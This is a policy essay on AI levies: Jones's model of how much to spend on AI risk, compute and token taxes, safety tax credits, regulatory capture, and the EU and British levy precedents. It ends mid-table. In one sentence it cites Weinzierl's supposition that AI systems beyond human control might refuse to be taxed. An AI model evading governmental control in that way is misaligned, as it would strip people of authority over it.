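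### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starting from the value people put on their own safety. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based largely on the extra pay people want for risky jobs. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

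He also compared AI with Covid-19. He estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and argued that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least that large.

His model turns this into a choice between consuming now and surviving later. Society has income *y* and spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, which leaves *c* = *y* − *x* to consume. The probability of catastrophe, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. Society chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

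*u*(*y* − *x*) + β(1 − δ(*x*))*V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction people get from consumption, *V* is the value of the life they have ahead if they survive, and β discounts the future a little. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would have been in consumption. With some rearranging, that gives:

*x*/*c* = η × δ × β*V*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)

The last term is the value of future life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Spending should therefore be higher when the risk is greater, when people value their lives more and when spending reduces the risk more.

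Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining risk is 1% and future life is worth 100 years of consumption. These multiply to 1, so the share of income society should spend depends only on η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.1, society should spend about 9% of its income. If η is 0.01, it should spend about 1%. If even the first dollar does too little good, it should spend nothing, however serious the risk.

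Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even without giving weight to future generations. In the United States that is about $300 billion a year, far more than any government spends on testing AI. A 3% tax on AI revenue would raise that much only if revenue reached $10 trillion.

The weak point is η, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas economists have decades of evidence on what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. There may not be enough qualified researchers to use $300 billion well, at least at first. Some of the spending could also take forms other than research. Most of the 4% in the Covid comparison was economic activity people gave up, and the equivalent for AI might be releasing models more slowly.

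Jones's result is a good reason to think that society spends too little on AI safety, but it is a much weaker guide to who should pay. A government that accepted his argument could fund more safety work through income tax, borrowing or a levy on developers, and people would be equally well protected in each case.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

A tax on computing power would raise money for research and also change how developers behave. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this change in behaviour among developers who compete to build a powerful and possibly dangerous technology. Each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. The researchers used a computer to find the point at which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending.

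When the developers are alike, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely if and only if extra compute adds more to what the systems can do than to how well developers can control them.

Suppose a tax leads developers to use half as much compute, and this cuts performance by 40% and safety by 20%. Their systems are then weaker, with more protection relative to their power. If performance instead falls by 20% and safety by 40%, the tax reduces protection more than danger, and cheaper compute would have been safer.

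Nobody has a good enough measure of safety to settle which case is closer to the truth. Developers have clearly shown that more compute improves performance, which favours the tax. But testing models, studying their internal workings and using AI to do safety research also need compute, and safety may improve quickly as developers spend more on it.

Spending the tax revenue on research could produce methods that let every developer get more safety from the same resources. If performance scales faster than safety, the tax and this research both help, but if safety scales faster, the tax does harm that the research has to offset. The research might also help less than expected, because a developer that can reach its usual level of safety with fewer resources might put the resources it saves into performance. A legislature could reduce the risk from the tax by exempting compute used for safety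 work, though developers would then have a reason to overstate how much of their work is safety work.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer could also make disaster as unlikely as the government wanted, presumably because its rivals could no longer keep up. Helping a developer much more concerned about safety than the others usually made everyone safer, but helping one only somewhat more concerned often made things worse. A government should therefore be careful about handing levy money back to developers that promise to use it responsibly. Grants to universities and independent testers avoid most of this problem because these groups don't compete to build the most powerful model.

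### Tax credits instead of a levy

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel propose a tax credit for companies that do safety research. A company would subtract part of the cost of qualifying research from its tax bill. With a 20% credit, $50 million of research would cost the company $40 million.

A tax credit has some advantages over a levy. The people doing the research would have access to the newest models and know where those models tend to fail. The government wouldn't need a new agency to choose projects, and developers would object less to a tax cut than to a tax.

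However, an ordinary credit wouldn't solve the problem in the earlier example, where a $10 million method would save each developer only $3 million. A 20% credit would reduce the cost to $8 million, and each developer would still leave the work to somebody else. The credit would have to exceed 70% to give any of them a reason to go ahead. At that rate, the public would pay for most of the research, while the company would choose the topic and decide whether to publish.

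A credit is also worth little to unprofitable developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic unless the government pays it in cash, because they have no tax bill to subtract it from.

Companies would also be tempted to relabel ordinary work as safety research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a tax cut for Chinese companies that spent enough on research, and estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research that companies reported. AI safety would be even harder to define. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both safety research and product development, and a company would probably have done much of it anyway.

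Credits would suit work that a tax inspector can recognise, such as paying an outside laboratory to test a model. A levy that funds independent grants is better for research meant to help everyone, because the public could insist on seeing the results.

### Do regulators serve the industries that pay them?

The main objection to charging developers is that a regulator may come to serve the companies that fund it, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Even without bribery, an agency that depends on a few companies for its budget may avoid quarrels with them, or put more effort into services they value than into protecting the public.

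The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator of savings banks, is the most worrying example of a regulator funded by the companies it supervised. Banks could switch to another regulator by changing their legal status. Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, had provided between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. An AI regulator could easily depend even more on one company, because so few companies train the largest models.

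New York's Department of Financial Services is a more encouraging example. It too relies on the companies it regulates for funding, but in 2014 it took $2.24 billion from BNP Paribas, a French bank, in a settlement over violations of US sanctions. A company can't reduce its share of the department's costs by demanding gentler treatment, and a bank that wants to do business in New York has few good ways to avoid the department. AI developers could threaten to withdraw their models from New York, but they would lose a very large market.

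The best evidence on how industry funding affects a regulator's work comes from drug regulation. In 1992, after years of complaints about delays, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing their products. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It aimed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and later within 10. Fees now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

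The FDA hired more reviewers, and decisions came faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that, even on very pessimistic assumptions, drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life, far fewer than earlier access saved.

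*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), however, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects. These findings are compatible with the favourable estimate, since faster reviews can help patients overall and still let through some drugs that slower reviews would have caught.

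Any harm seems to have come more from the deadlines than from the fees. But companies wouldn't have agreed to the fees so readily without the deadlines. Every five years the FDA negotiates new goals with the industry before Congress renews the law. If Congress failed to renew it, the agency would have to lay off many reviewers, so everyone is under pressure to reach a deal.

Drug companies also influenced what their fees paid for. They wanted quick decisions, and the fees funded those, but for the programme's first ten years the FDA couldn't use the money to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. AI developers might also prefer to pay for fast processing of their paperwork and leave somebody else to pay for investigations after a release. New York's charge avoids this for now, because it covers the cost of the whole Act and the office has no release decisions to speed up. A future law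 that made developers wait for approval would create the same pressure for deadlines.

Congress protected the FDA from the common practice of introducing industry fees and then cutting an agency's ordinary budget. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's own funding at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. New York's Act has no such maintenance-of-effort rule. Developers can pay the whole cost of the office, which is good for taxpayers but leaves the office with no other income if a court or Congress strikes down the charge.

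### The European Union's supervisory fee

The European Union (EU) has had trouble with how to divide the cost of oversight among companies, a question that New York left open. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay the European Commission, the EU's executive, for supervising them. The first year's fees came to about €45 million. Each company's share depends on how many people in the EU use its service each month, up to a limit of 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income.

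The limit causes a problem that would be worse in AI. A company that makes a loss has no net income, so its limit is zero and it pays nothing, even if it has many users and takes up a lot of the regulator's time. Profitable companies have to cover the difference, and Meta was right to complain about this. Under the same rule, an AI developer could spend billions on training dangerous models and pay nothing towards supervision because that spending had left it without a profit.

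Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The judges accepted that the EU could charge platforms for supervision but ruled that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions addressed to each company, when it should have used a delegated act, a more formal kind of regulation. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake, and the companies did not get their money back straight away.

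New York should learn from this before it sends its first bills. A developer that receives a large bill will want to know why its share is bigger than a rival's, and "pro rata" doesn't adequately explain the difference. State law differs from EU law, and the Act gives the office broad power to make rules, which it should use to publish a formula, invite comments and formally adopt it. The office should also avoid basing shares on profit.

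### Britain's gambling levy

Britain's statutory gambling levy is the closest working model for a charge on AI developers that would cover safety research and harm as well as oversight. It pays for a general research programme, which neither the EU's fee nor New York's charge does.

Gambling companies used to contribute voluntarily to research, education and treatment. They chose how much to give and to whom, and some gave as little as £1. Researchers who took the money faced questions about their independence, and services couldn't be sure of their income from year to year. In April 2025 the government replaced this system with a compulsory levy, which it expected to raise about £100 million a year.

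Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers after paying out winnings. Online betting companies and casinos pay the highest rate, partly because the government links their products to more harm. The money then goes to three purposes:

- 20% pays for research, through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency;
- 30% pays for prevention;
- 50% pays for treatment, through the National Health Service in England and its equivalents in Scotland and Wales.

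The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the levy, but neither it nor the companies award the research grants. A betting company that dislikes a study can't threaten to stop paying for the next one. This separation protects against capture better than asking researchers to declare conflicts of interest, and an AI levy could easily copy it. In the United States, for example, the Treasury could collect the money and the National Science Foundation could award the grants.

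At 1.1%, the top rate of Britain's gambling levy, $100 billion of AI revenue would yield $1.1 billion. Divided the same way as the gambling levy, that would provide $220 million for research, $330 million for prevention and $550 million for people who had suffered harm. AI developers could also pay different rates, as gambling companies do, and those that train the most capable models could pay a higher one.

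The gambling levy's split, with half the money going to treatment, would be harder to copy. Doctors can diagnose and treat a gambling disorder, and the health service already has clinics for it. An AI levy would have to cover people who lost a job, fell for a convincing fraud or took dangerous advice from a chatbot, and no single service helps all of them. A levy aimed at catastrophic risk should put most of its money into research and testing instead of treatment, because its purpose would be to prevent the harm.

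The British levy is too new to show whether it reduces gambling harm, but it has already shown that a government can take control of research money away from an industry while still making the industry pay. The change led GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the industry's old contributions, to announce that it would close, and the services it had funded had to look for money from the new system.

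## The case against special taxes on compute and tokens

Opponents of AI levies make two independent arguments. They say that a tax on compute or tokens is a costly way to raise money, and that a government shouldn't promise the revenue from any tax to one purpose in advance.

### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

Much of the case against a compute tax goes back to a 1971 theorem. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees concluded that a government that wants to redistribute income as well as raise money should tax what consumers buy, not what businesses buy from each other. Economists call this principle production efficiency, because taxes on consumer purchases don't change how businesses make things.

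An agency, for example, could translate a technical manual in two ways. Without AI, a translator needs 10 hours at $30 an hour, or $300. With $150 worth of AI, the translator needs 4 hours and the total falls to $270. The table compares a tax on the AI with a tax on the finished manual, assuming that competition keeps the agency's price close to its costs.

| | No tax | 25% tax on AI | $30 tax on each manual |
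|---|---|---|---|
| Method | With AI | Without AI | With AI |
| Cost before tax | $270 | $300 | $270 |
| Price to the customer | $270 | $300 | $300 |
| Government revenue | $0 | $0 | $30 |

The tax on AI would raise the cost of the AI method to $307.50, so the agency goes back to the old method. Customers pay $300 under either tax, but only the tax on manuals raises any money. Under the tax on AI, the agency spends the extra $30 on work that AI would have done more cheaply.

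A 10% tax on AI would do no damage here. The agency would keep using AI, the price would rise to $285 and the government would collect $15, just as if it had taxed the manual. But across a whole economy, almost any rate will push some businesses into a worse method. A higher rate pushes more of them to switch and makes each switch more wasteful.

The translator's six extra hours are a waste only if the translator could have spent them on other work. The theorem assumes that markets clear, so people who want a job at the going wage can find one. If the translator would otherwise be unemployed, the tax on AI wastes less than $30 and perhaps nothing.

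The general proof runs roughly like this:

1. What matters to consumers is the prices they pay and the wages they take home, and not the prices businesses charge each other.
2. A government that can tax every sale to consumers, and every kind of labour, can set those prices and wages separately from the ones businesses face.
3. Imagine that it has found its best taxes but that businesses are still producing wastefully.
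4. It could then slightly cut the price of something that households buy and never sell, such as electricity, and businesses could meet the extra demand by wasting less.
5. Some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off, so the taxes weren't the best ones after all.

The result holds only if the government leaves no excess business profits untaxed and can tax each kind of good and labour at its own rate, and if production doesn't harm bystanders. AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so supporters of a levy can reply in several ways.

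### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) used the theorem to sort proposed AI taxes. They imagined the economy changing in two stages. In stage one, human work loses much of its economic importance, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage two, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and also absorb a growing share of it.

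| Tax | What it works like | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Tax on equipment | Mainly stage two |
| Robot tax | Tax on equipment | Mainly stage two |
| Token tax on consumers | Sales tax | Stage one |
| Tax on robot services, such as home cleaning | Sales tax | Stage one |
| Digital services tax on consumers | Sales tax | Stage one |

Compute is reproducible capital, meaning equipment that companies build more of when doing so is profitable. A tax on compute leads them to build less, whereas a tax on land does not change the amount of land.

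The effect of a token tax depends on the buyer. If a household pays $20 a month for a chatbot, a 3% tax adds 60 cents and works like a sales tax. If an accountancy firm buys $1 million worth of tokens, the same rate adds $30,000 to its costs and gives it a reason to do the work some other way. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid this by collecting the tax through a value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that lets businesses claim back what they pay on their inputs. The firm would get its $30,000 back, but the household would still pay its 60 cents. Casar's tax would cover sales to businesses too, because he wants to stop businesses from replacing people with AI.

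Stage one does not describe the economy in 2026, when most adults of working age still have jobs. For an economy like this, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing most consumer goods equally. A token tax on consumers would therefore do little harm now, but there is no strong reason to set it higher than the tax on other purchases.

In stage two, the usual advice against taxing equipment no longer holds. A sales tax can't reach AI systems that put their output into their own expansion, so the government has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more this year leaves less to grow for later. If β is the weight people give to wellbeing next year compared with this year, the best tax rate in their simplest model is:

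τ = 1 − β

With β at 0.96, the government should take about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year, however fast that capital grows. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the money less, and in this model the two effects cancel out. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, the rate is higher, about 11% in one of the paper's examples.

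Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubted that a tax would matter much if humans no longer controlled AI systems, because the systems might not let anyone tax them.

### Who would bear the cost

The economist Brian Albrecht argued in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that a compute tax would affect the whole economy, because drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use computing power. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

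Albrecht also compared the tax to tariffs, and claimed that a 10% tariff on imported car parts becomes a 30% tax on the finished car. A single 10% tax on parts can't add more than about 10% to the cost of the car, so the increase could reach 30% only if the government taxed the same parts several times.

A tax on AI revenue can tax the same value more than once. Say a developer sells $100 worth of model access to a software company, which builds it into a product and sells that to a law firm for $200. A 3% tax on both sales comes to $9. If one company did both jobs, the tax would be only $6. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to input taxes because the final burden depends on how many companies a product passes through. A credit for tax already paid would solve the problem.

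Both critics expect a compute tax to drive computing abroad and raise little revenue, and they think workers would end up paying much of it. Investors can move their money elsewhere, so they would build fewer data centres until the after-tax return matched what they could earn there. Most workers can't move as easily, and with less equipment they would produce less and earn less. This is a reasonable argument about workers as a whole, but a translator who keeps a job that AI would have taken may gain from the tax even if average pay falls.

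Michel applied similar reasoning to payroll taxes, which supporters of AI levies say encourage businesses to replace workers with machines. Economists generally believe that employers recover these taxes by paying lower wages. In the earlier example, a worker on $50,000 cost $53,825 with payroll tax, so the employer bought a $52,000 machine. If the tax had lowered the worker's pay to about $46,450, the total cost would have been $50,000 and the worker would have kept the job. But wages take time to adjust and can't legally fall below the minimum wage, so payroll taxes could still put some people out of work.

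### Cato's model data centre

A small tax on revenue can take a large share of profit. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel, 2026) applies a 3% revenue tax to a hypothetical data centre designed by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation. The data centre cost $1 billion to build, takes in $220 million a year and keeps 15% of that, or $33 million, as profit before tax. The new tax would be $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit.

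Walczak had estimated that existing taxes would take from 24% of the data centre's profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California. The new tax would raise these figures to 44% and 100%. If the data centre kept only 10% of its revenue as profit, total taxes would exceed its profit in four of the 12 places Walczak studied.

A revenue tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin. A 3% tax takes 6% of the profit of a company with a 50% margin and all the profit of a company with a 3% margin. Wyden wants the tax to fall mostly on the largest technology companies, but these may also have the highest margins, in which case the tax would take a smaller share of their profit than of other companies' profit.

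Michel's calculation assumes that the data centre can't raise its prices. If it could charge about 3.1% more without losing business, its customers would pay the whole tax and its profit would still be $33 million. Since every data centre in the country would owe the same tax, its domestic competitors would have the same reason to raise prices. Owners and customers would probably share the tax, but critics shouldn't subtract all of it from the owners' profits and then count it again as a cost to customers or workers. In Santa Clara County, four fifths of the total tax burden would come from existing taxes, chiefly on property and electricity.

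### Do sellers absorb more of an earmarked tax?

Companies might bear more of a tax themselves if they approved of what it paid for. Okajima, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a laboratory experiment for *The Impact of Earmarked Taxes on Supply Curve Shifts*, which Public Finance Review published in 2026.

Researchers had 168 students at Waseda University in Tokyo trade an imaginary good in groups of seven buyers and seven sellers. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and the students earned real money by agreeing on a price better than their limit. In two of the three versions, sellers paid a tax of 100 yen, about a dollar. The researchers told some of them that the tax would go back into research funding and others that it would go to the Japanese Red Cross.

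Sellers passed the entire research tax on to buyers. When the money went to the Red Cross, prices were about 20 to 30 yen lower, so sellers absorbed between a fifth and a third of the tax. (One passage in the paper says buyers paid more under the Red Cross tax, but they paid less according to the price data.) The difference was about 36 yen in markets where sellers stood to gain more than buyers. Where buyers stood to gain more, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

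A student who gives up 25 yen for the Red Cross isn't much like a company with shareholders. The comparison may also have been unfair to ordinary taxes, because people may mind paying for the researchers' own work more than paying for roads. If AI companies did absorb part of the tax, customers would pay less but have less reason to cut back on AI, which is a drawback if the aim is to slow automation. Okajima and colleagues drew the same conclusion about taxes on harmful goods.

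### When a small robot tax makes sense

The production efficiency theorem requires a government that can tax every kind of labour at its own rate. Real governments can't do that. They tax a nurse and a welder with the same income in the same way, even if a machine is about to replace only one of them.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but can see only people's incomes. If it gives generous benefits to anyone who earns $40,000 a year, a consultant who makes $100 an hour can qualify by working 400 hours. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes working fewer hours to qualify less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more.

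The best tax is small and temporary. The December 2020 draft put it at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older workers who chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can't change it now. Younger people can still train for other work, and a permanent tax would give them less reason to. The government would find it hard to stick to this plan, because at every later date it would want to help a new group of workers who had already chosen their occupation.

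The model doesn't support Bill Gates's case for a robot tax to replace lost wage taxes, because automation in the model raises total tax revenue.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) reached a similar answer with fewer assumptions about who does what. Its formula mainly requires an estimate of how a technology changes wages at different income levels. Using evidence on industrial robots in the United States, the April 2022 draft put the tax at between 3.78% and 6.42%. In December, *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reported a range of 1% to 3.7% for the same study. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

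The best rate could also fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot may then have less effect on wages. A badly designed income tax could justify a larger tax on robots, or even a subsidy, but Costinot and Werning found that the benefit would be minimal.

Casar's starting rates of 2% and 3% are close to these estimates, and Weinberg's 10% is well above them. But both studies concern machines that widen the gap between low and high earners. If AI instead replaces well-paid programmers and lawyers, as it may, the same reasoning could support a subsidy for AI, since cheaper AI would narrow the gap.

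Korinek and Lockwood accept a related argument, that a tax on machines that replace workers could encourage inventors to develop tools that help workers instead. This may be worth some lost output where redistributing income is costly, and they say similar reasoning applies to compute and token taxes. The argument would no longer hold once human labour had lost most of its value, so it supports a tax only during the transition.

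### Taxing harm

Diamond and Mirrlees also assumed that production doesn't harm consumers directly. If a factory pollutes a river, a tax equal to the damage improves matters even though it raises the factory's costs, because the factory was harming other people without paying for it.

If the government wastes the revenue from a corrective tax, the tax is justified only when it prevents a great deal of harm. Supporters of these taxes often say they are justified even if the revenue is wasted, without adding that condition. The table gives two invented cases, each starting with 1,000 uses of a product and a tax on each use equal to the harm it does to other people.

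| | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and tax per use | $5 | $50 |
| Uses that stop | 100 | 800 |
| Average loss to the buyer from each | $2.50 | $25 |
| Net gain from the uses that stop | $250 | $20,000 |
| Revenue from the uses that continue | $4,500 | $10,000 |

Society gains in both cases if the government returns the money or spends it on something worth its cost. If the government spends it on something useless, society loses $4,250 in the first case but still gains $10,000 in the second. So a corrective tax that changes behaviour a lot can benefit society even if the revenue is wasted, but it also raises less revenue.

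The economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize winner, has supported a compute tax as a way to slow automation. Albrecht agreed that the tax would slow automation but disputed that this is a benefit. Reason Foundation also objected to treating computing as a vice, like smoking. A token tax would charge a fraudster and a doctor the same rate, although only the fraudster is doing harm. In Economic Forces, Albrecht pointed out that AI may also benefit people who don't pay for it, by making chips cheaper or leading to new inventions, which would be a reason to subsidise it. He didn't trust that argument much either, because supporters can make almost any policy look good by inventing side effects that nobody has measured.

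A tax on training very large models would more directly target the danger that worries safety researchers, since relatively few companies train such models. But in Jensen and colleagues' model, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if it weakens the AI systems more than it weakens developers' control over them.

### The case against reserving the money

Even a good tax can raise too much or too little for the purpose it funds. A government gets the most from its budget when the last dollar spent on each purpose does equal good. If another dollar would do more good in hospitals than in job programmes, the government should move money from job programmes to hospitals.

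Suppose that an extra $1 billion spent elsewhere in the budget always produces $1.5 billion in benefits, while a jobs programme becomes less useful as it grows:

| Spending on the jobs programme | Benefit from that billion |
|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Second $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Third $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Fourth $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

Suppose the government should spend $2 billion on the programme and reserves an AI tax to fund it. If the tax raises $4 billion, the extra $2 billion produces $1.5 billion in benefits when it could have produced $3 billion elsewhere. If the tax raises only $1 billion, the programme goes without another $1 billion that would have been worth spending. The tax raises the right amount only if AI companies happen to sell enough tokens to yield $2 billion, and even then the amount may be wrong a year later.

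Fixed shares within a fund have the same problem. Salinas's bill gives each of its five funds a fifth of the revenue, but it is very unlikely that energy loans and highways both need that much. Casar's bill limits training to 20% of the fund, so the agency couldn't move most of the money to training if it turned out to work better than public jobs. A corrective tax is even less likely to raise the amount a programme needs, because its rate depends on the harm rather than the programme's cost.

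The objection assumes that a legislature would spend the money better without an earmark, but it might not. People who will lose their jobs in 2029 mostly don't know it yet, so they aren't lobbying for help. If Congress gave the jobs programme nothing, the country would lose $2 billion in benefits compared with the best budget. Reserving $4 billion for the programme would reduce that loss to $1.5 billion. With different numbers, the earmark could easily be the worse choice, so the case for it depends on how badly legislators would otherwise neglect its purpose.

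A less rigid law could reserve the first $2 billion for the programme, send anything above that to the general fund and require Congress to reconsider the limit every few years. New York's charge on developers largely avoids the problem, because the state sets the charge to cover the office's costs.

### What critics would tax instead

Many critics want a broad tax on consumption. Muresianu pointed out that the United States is the only developed country without a VAT, and would use one to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. A broad tax applies whether a person or an AI system made the product, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI.

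A tax on all purchases reaches the rich as well as workers. At a rate of 25%, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. Korinek and Lockwood show that this is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on the wealth people already own. Shareholders in AI companies would pay when they spent their gains. But they may never spend most of that money, while someone who has lost a job would pay the tax on almost everything they bought. The government could fix this with a payment to everyone. With a 10% tax and a payment of $5,000, a person who buys $20,000 worth of goods a year pays $2,000 in tax and comes out $3,000 ahead, while someone who buys $1 million worth pays $95,000 more than they get back.

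Another option is to tax excess profits, meaning returns above the minimum investors require. In theory, a cash-flow tax does this by letting companies deduct all their investment at once but not the interest on their debts. At a rate of 25%, a company that invests $100 million saves $25 million in tax, so it puts in only $75 million of its own. If the project pays back $108 million a year later, the company owes $27 million and keeps $81 million. That is an 8% return, the same as without the tax, so the project still goes ahead if 8% was just enough to justify it. If the project pays back $150 million, the government collects $37.5 million.

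This works only if the government treats losses as generously as gains. A developer that spent $10 billion on data centres and had no profits would be entitled to $2.5 billion in cash, which would be hard to defend to voters. High profits are also difficult to interpret. If nine in ten AI companies fail, the survivor's enormous return may be only what investors needed to take the risk.

Michel thinks existing taxes on profits and capital gains already apply to those who gain most from AI. He puts the top federal tax rate at roughly 40% for both wages and corporate investment. But investors don't pay capital gains tax until they sell, so a shareholder in a successful AI company may owe nothing on the shares' rising value for many years.

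Some economists would instead raise taxes on capital income in general, including dividends, interest and capital gains. Albrecht and Michel reject this, as they reject a compute tax, because they expect it to reduce investment and wages. Weinzierl replied that most countries tax capital income anyway, and that they may be right to. He thought people may be more willing to accept the economic system if they see the biggest winners paying, and that this could be worth far more than the lost investment. Korinek and Lockwood also see promise in public shareholdings, which give the government a return without discouraging investment.

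These taxes help displaced workers only if the government spends some of the revenue on them. Weinzierl would use consumption tax revenue to subsidise work, including work that means a lot to people but pays badly or not at all. Muresianu would let businesses deduct more of their training costs. He would also weaken the rule that makes employers pay more for unemployment insurance after layoffs, which he argues makes them reluctant to hire. But that rule is one of the few existing charges on layoffs, so weakening it would make it cheaper to replace workers with AI.

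## What would be taxed and how the tax could be avoided

A tax must be based on something an inspector can measure. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits*, nobody has settled whether to measure AI as an asset, as income or as an economic activity. Legislators have mostly looked for numbers companies already record.

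| Tax base | Unit | Who has the records | An easy way to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | The developer, and the cloud company if the developer rents chips | Train more efficiently or train abroad |
| Tokens | Number or value of tokens | The AI company, and its cloud company | Count tokens differently |
| AI revenue | Dollars of sales | The AI company and its customers | Describe the sales as something else |
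| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours | The electricity supplier, or the operator if it generates its own | Use data centres abroad |

### Training compute

To find the number of operations in a training run, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their average speed and by how long they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that large cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training models or running them.

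A government could tax chip-hours instead, one of several measures Albrecht mentioned in Economic Forces. The training run above takes 24 million chip-hours. With chips twice as fast, it would take 12 million, so the developer would pay half as much tax for the same model.

Counting operations solves that problem, but developers also keep finding ways to train a model with fewer operations. Gordon and Patel pointed out that this shrinks the base of a compute tax. A high threshold makes the loss larger. Suppose a government charged $1 million for every 10²⁵ operations above 10²⁶. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model would owe $2 million. If it then learned to train an equally capable model with a quarter fewer operations, it would need 0.9 × 10²⁶ and owe nothing.

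Capable models can fall far below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that its model uses 37 billion parameters, or internal numbers, for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for training, a thirtieth of the threshold. Outsiders can make this estimate only because DeepSeek published the figures. A tax office would need a developer's own records if the developer kept its figures secret.

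New York's charge is less exposed to this problem, since one model above 10²⁶ operations is enough for the whole company to meet its compute test. But a developer that kept all its models below the threshold would owe nothing, however capable they were. Sanders's threshold of 10²⁵ would catch more of these models, but would still miss DeepSeek-V3. A legislature could lower the threshold over time and use a revenue test to exempt small developers.

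Training is the easiest kind of computing to move abroad. No customer is waiting for an answer, so the data centre can be anywhere, and the developer can bring the finished model home as a file. A law could tax every model sold in the country, wherever its developer trained it, but inspectors would then depend on records from foreign data centres.

### Tokens

AI companies count tokens with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces. One tokenizer might treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another splits it into three. Each company can write its own tokenizer, so a company that owed a fixed amount per token could switch to longer tokens and owe less tax for the same answers. Irwin and colleagues are not very worried about this because they think the tax would encourage companies to use tokens efficiently and save energy. Longer tokens can save some computing, but the government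 would collect less money for the same AI work.

The token count also depends on the language. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) cited David Friedman, a critic of the tax, who said that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English and that some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. A fixed charge per token would make speakers of those languages pay more for the same help, and so would a percentage of the price wherever companies bill by the token.

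Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to say what one token is, and that a tax without a clear base is in trouble. This is a strong objection to taxing the number of tokens but a weaker one to taxing their value, because customers are billed in dollars however the company counts tokens.

### Fixed charges and percentages

A fixed charge per token also stops working when token prices fall quickly. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 at first and the price falls by 90% a year. The table compares a fixed tax of 20 cents per million tokens with a 2% tax for a customer who spends $1,000 a month before tax.

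| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Tokens the customer buys | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
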